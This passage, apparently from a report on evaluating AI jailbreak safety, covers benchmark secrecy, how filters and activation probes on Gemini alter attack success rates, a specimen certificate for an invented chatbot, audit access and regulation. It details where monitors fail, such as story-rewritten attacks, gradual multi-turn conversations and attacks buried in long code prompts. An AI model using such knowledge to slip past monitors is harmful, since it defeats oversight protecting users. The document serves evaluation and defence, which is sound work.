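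The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check whether the prompts are realistic, whether the labels are right, or whether one company's models have an unfair advantage. By contrast, readers of Young's study can see from a few printed prompts that some of its "attacks" are debatable. Secrecy also deprives researchers of prompts they could use to study and fix weaknesses, and McGregor and colleagues accept that many research benchmarks should stay public for this reason.

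As a compromise, MLCommons withholds the attack prompts and code from the public but keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review. The value of this review depends on who chooses the reviewers and whether they can publish criticism. Outsiders may also have to trust claims of secrecy. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers rate their own precautions without requiring proof, including whether they have shared the data with a paying partner.

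Testers could reduce this conflict by publishing each private set after they retire it, leaving out any prompts that would still be dangerous. Outsiders could then check the prompts and labels, although only after buyers had relied on the scores.

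## Deployed systems, audits and the law

A test suite tests only what the tester connects it to, even if the suite is secret and no developer has trained on it. Testers often connect it to a model through a programming interface, but most people use the same model inside an app with its own filters, instructions and tools. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, call the trained neural network the *model*, the application built on it the *product*, and the product together with its monitoring, staff and users the *system*. Buyers need to know about the system, which may be safer or less safe than a result for the model suggests.

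### Too harsh or too kind

When a tester runs a fixed suite of tests on a model by itself, the result may make the full service look more dangerous or safer than it is.

| What the full service has | The model's result is usually | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Too harsh | They stop some harmful answers that the model would give |
| Activation monitors | Too harsh | They catch some attacks from the model's internal signals |
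| Hidden instructions | Either | They can make the model stricter or more compliant |
| A lower reasoning setting | Too kind | Models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less |
| Tools | Too kind | Tools bring in hostile text and let the model act |
| Long conversations | Too kind | Attackers can build up to a request over many messages |
| Account-level enforcement | Too harsh | The company can ban people who keep attacking |
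| Silent updates | Either | They can fix weaknesses or create them |

Shamsi and colleagues had software rewrite hidden instructions and found that these instructions can matter a great deal. Tools can also make a harmless output harmful. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can safely save a sensitive picture on a user's computer but could do harm by emailing it to the wrong person. They also report that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. Maple and colleagues left tools and multi-message attacks out of the MLCommons benchmark, so its grades probably overstate the safety of an agent or a chatbot that holds long conversations.

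The benefit of a filter depends on which attacks it misses. Let $c$ be the share of attacks with which the model complies, and $m$ the share of *those* attacks that the filter misses. Then

$$\text{ASR of the system}=c\times m.$$

If the model complies with 40% of attacks and the filter misses 5% of those, the system's attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. But if the filter and the model fail on the same attacks, the share the filter misses, $m$, is close to 1 and the filter adds almost no protection. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination.

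### Google's monitors for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a safeguard called an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal signals as input. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed those signals. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with a full language model doing the same job.

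| Prompts | Missed by the chosen probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requests inside ready-made jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Plain, short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26% | 14% |
| Attack requests newly rewritten as stories | 42% | 21% |

The probe did best on the ready-made jailbreaks, the closest of the five sets to a target-agnostic suite. It missed fewer of them than of the plain requests, perhaps because a jailbreak template gives a monitor more to detect. A tester who used only such a suite would have greatly overestimated the probe.

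Kramár and colleagues call the last set "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version, another Gemini model rewrote each request once, without feedback. An earlier version that repeatedly revised its prompts wasn't significantly better. New wording alone therefore raised the miss rate from 2.4% to 42%. They also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who do adapt.

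These are the probe's miss rates, not attack success rates against Gemini, which may refuse a prompt that the probe missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model complies with 40% of attacks however they are worded, and that whether the probe misses an attack is independent of whether the model complies. A ready-made suite run on the model alone would give an attack success rate of 40%. The same suite run on the model and probe together would give about 1%, but newly rewritten attacks would succeed about 17% of the time. The 40% figure therefore overstates the deployed system's risk, and the 1% figure greatly understates it for anyone worried about attackers who write their own prompts.

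Prompt length can matter just as much. A simpler probe, which averaged its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those in very long prompts full of computer code, because the harmless code lowered the average. The chosen probe avoids this by taking the highest score from any short stretch of text.

A monitor also has an alarm threshold, which the company can adjust without changing the model. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the production versions may have different thresholds and miss rates.

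### Bans and updates

Most suites ignore the possibility that a company will ban the attacker. Let $s$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds unnoticed and $q$ the probability that it gets the account banned. The chance of a success before the ban is

$$\frac{s}{s+q}.$$

With $s=0.3\%$ and $q=10\%$, that chance is about 3%. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts without a ban would have a 95% chance, but so would an attacker with 100 accounts that can be banned. The value of bans thus depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, and Wang and colleagues call for more research on proving users' identities. Bans also do little good if a single answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

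Companies can change a hosted system at any time. Last month's test result may overstate the current risk if the company has since patched a reported jailbreak, or understate it if the company has loosened a filter to reduce false alarms. Outsiders can look for changes by regularly rerunning a sample of old attacks, but even if 100 attacks all fail, that would rule out only a success rate above about 3%.

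### A specimen certificate

A usable certificate has to describe the system precisely enough for a reader to tell whether that system is still the one in service. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for red-teamers that cover the model's version and fine-tuning, the existing safeguards, the threat under study, and the testers' access and resources. A certificate also needs to state the judge's error rates, a level of confidence and an event that ends its validity. The following example is a certificate for an invented chatbot, Larkspur.

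| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 3.2, consumer app, build 1184, in English |
| Settings | Standard hidden instructions, medium reasoning, web search on, all filters on |
| Dates of test | 9–13 November 2026 |
| Attacks covered | 3,000 single messages, drawn at random from a defined pool of 2 million, built without access to any Larkspur model |
| Attacks not covered | Longer conversations, hostile web pages, repeated tries, attackers who revise their prompts |
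| Result | No successes. Filters blocked 2,410 attacks and the model resisted 590 |
| Judge error | Missed 30 of 200 real successes, in answers from Larkspur 2 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Validity ends | When the company changes the model, filters, instructions, tools or reasoning setting, when anyone publishes a working attack from the pool, or after 90 days |
| **It may assert** | "Fewer than 0.2% of attacks drawn from this pool would have succeeded on a single try against this system on these dates." |
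| **It may not assert** | "Larkspur 3.2 is secure against jailbreaks." |

The 0.2% allows for two kinds of uncertainty. After 3,000 tries with no flagged successes, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the judge would flag fewer than $3.7/3{,}000$, or 0.12%, of attacks from the pool. The judge missed 15% of the real successes in its own test, and with the same confidence its true miss rate is below 21%. The real success rate is then below

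$$\frac{0.12\%}{1-0.21}\approx0.16\%,$$

which the certificate rounds up. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the judge is no worse on Larkspur 3.2 than on Larkspur 2, which the tester can't check from a test with no known successes.

One published attack that works ends the certificate because attackers would copy it instead of drawing from the pool at random, though it wouldn't disprove the 0.2% claim. The 90-day limit is a judgment about how quickly attacks change, and a cautious tester might choose a shorter one.

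### What outside testers can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside testers need to do more than send prompts.

| What the tester can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Send fixed prompts | The success rate of a defined suite on the live service | Whether an attacker who adapts would succeed |
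| Send repeated queries and revise prompts | What a given attacker can achieve with a given budget | Which safeguard failed, and whether a better attacker would do more |
| Examine the model's internals | Weaknesses hidden behind filters, and abilities that further training could reveal | Whether the live service runs the same model with the same safeguards |

They argue that an auditor who can only send prompts to a deployed system can't study its filters separately from the model, and so may be unable to tell a robust model from a weak one behind a strict filter. Filters like this produced perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*. Internal access also allows more efficient attacks, including searches like GCG that use a model's weights.

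Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests. This would help with overfitting, because an auditor could search the training data for the suite's prompts. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that developers let auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights.

Cen and Alur (2024) see more value in testing a model through prompts. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because an auditor who queries the live service knows that the results come from the deployed system, while the weights a company shows an auditor might not be the ones it serves to the public. They agree that black-box access isn't always sufficient, so the two papers disagree less than the title of the first suggests. For a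 deployed system, the best evidence would come from using internal access to find weaknesses and then trying to exploit them through the public service.

Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a legal case, in which a court has to presume something until one side disproves it. The presumption can determine what a clean record means. If an auditor presumes that a system's ASR is below 1%, 50 failed attacks give no reason to change that presumption. If the auditor presumes that the ASR is at least 1%, the developer needs about 300 failed attacks in a row to disprove it with 95% confidence. A certificate should use the second presumption, because under the first a developer could pass most easily by running a small test.

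Later work mostly supports the case for deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that no sample of prompts can efficiently cover all possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on the tester's technique. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers often get only black-box access, and that developers decide whether to grant it.

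Sources use "grey-box" for different kinds of intermediate access. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, hidden instructions and records of tool use, but not to the model's weights. The second kind of access would be more useful for checking most of the settings on the Larkspur certificate.

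### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) states that developers may comply by other means and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk, "and not AI systems".

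A ready-made suite alone is unlikely to satisfy the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. They may have to adjust the tools, computing time or prompts, and even fine-tune the model. A fixed suite could match an attacker who copies jailbreaks, but not one who revises them. "State of the art" doesn't specify how many attacks a tester must run or what success rate is acceptable.

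Signatories also generally need independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of the access these evaluators should get, including a model's internal activations and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Tests on those versions can show what a model can do, but not what the public can get from the protected service. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that this judgment rests partly on benchmark scores, so a good score on a ready-made suite might help a developer avoid a more thorough test.

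### State laws in the US

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

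The section that sets out these duties doesn't specify a test method, a number of attacks or an acceptable ASR. A developer could apparently use a ready-made suite to test its safeguards, as long as it hadn't promised more in its framework. The law also doesn't require outside testing. An earlier draft included annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties.

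The law is also vague about when a result expires. Each large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law doesn't specify whether a change to a filter counts. Discovering a jailbreak isn't in itself a reportable incident, but developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company might have trouble defending a claim that its model was secure against weapons-related jailbreaks if it based that claim on the failure of a fixed suite of attacks.

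Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's amended RAISE Act with California's law, describing both as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. On that account, a ready-made suite could form part of the assessment but wouldn't cover other duties, such as reporting incidents. Cooley's account mentions no required attack test or pass mark.

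Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these compliance audits, so "safety audits" does not mean that auditors will test the models. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* says that, every year from 1 January 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has complied with its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

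Running a suite can't satisfy this requirement, because the auditor examines the company's conduct. But a suite could be all the attack testing that the auditor finds, since the audit of that testing is only as demanding as the company's framework. If the company promises in its framework only to run a named public suite before each release, the auditor can confirm that it did. A fixed suite would not be enough if the company had promised tests by attackers who adapt.

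### NIST and ISO

According to Casper and colleagues, NIST's voluntary Risk Management Framework recommends audits of system design and reliable operation. A suite's results could serve as evidence in such an audit, but NIST doesn't certify systems under the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, certifies how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation could run an attack suite as one of its regular checks, but the standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its chatbot failed against most of the attacks in a public suite.
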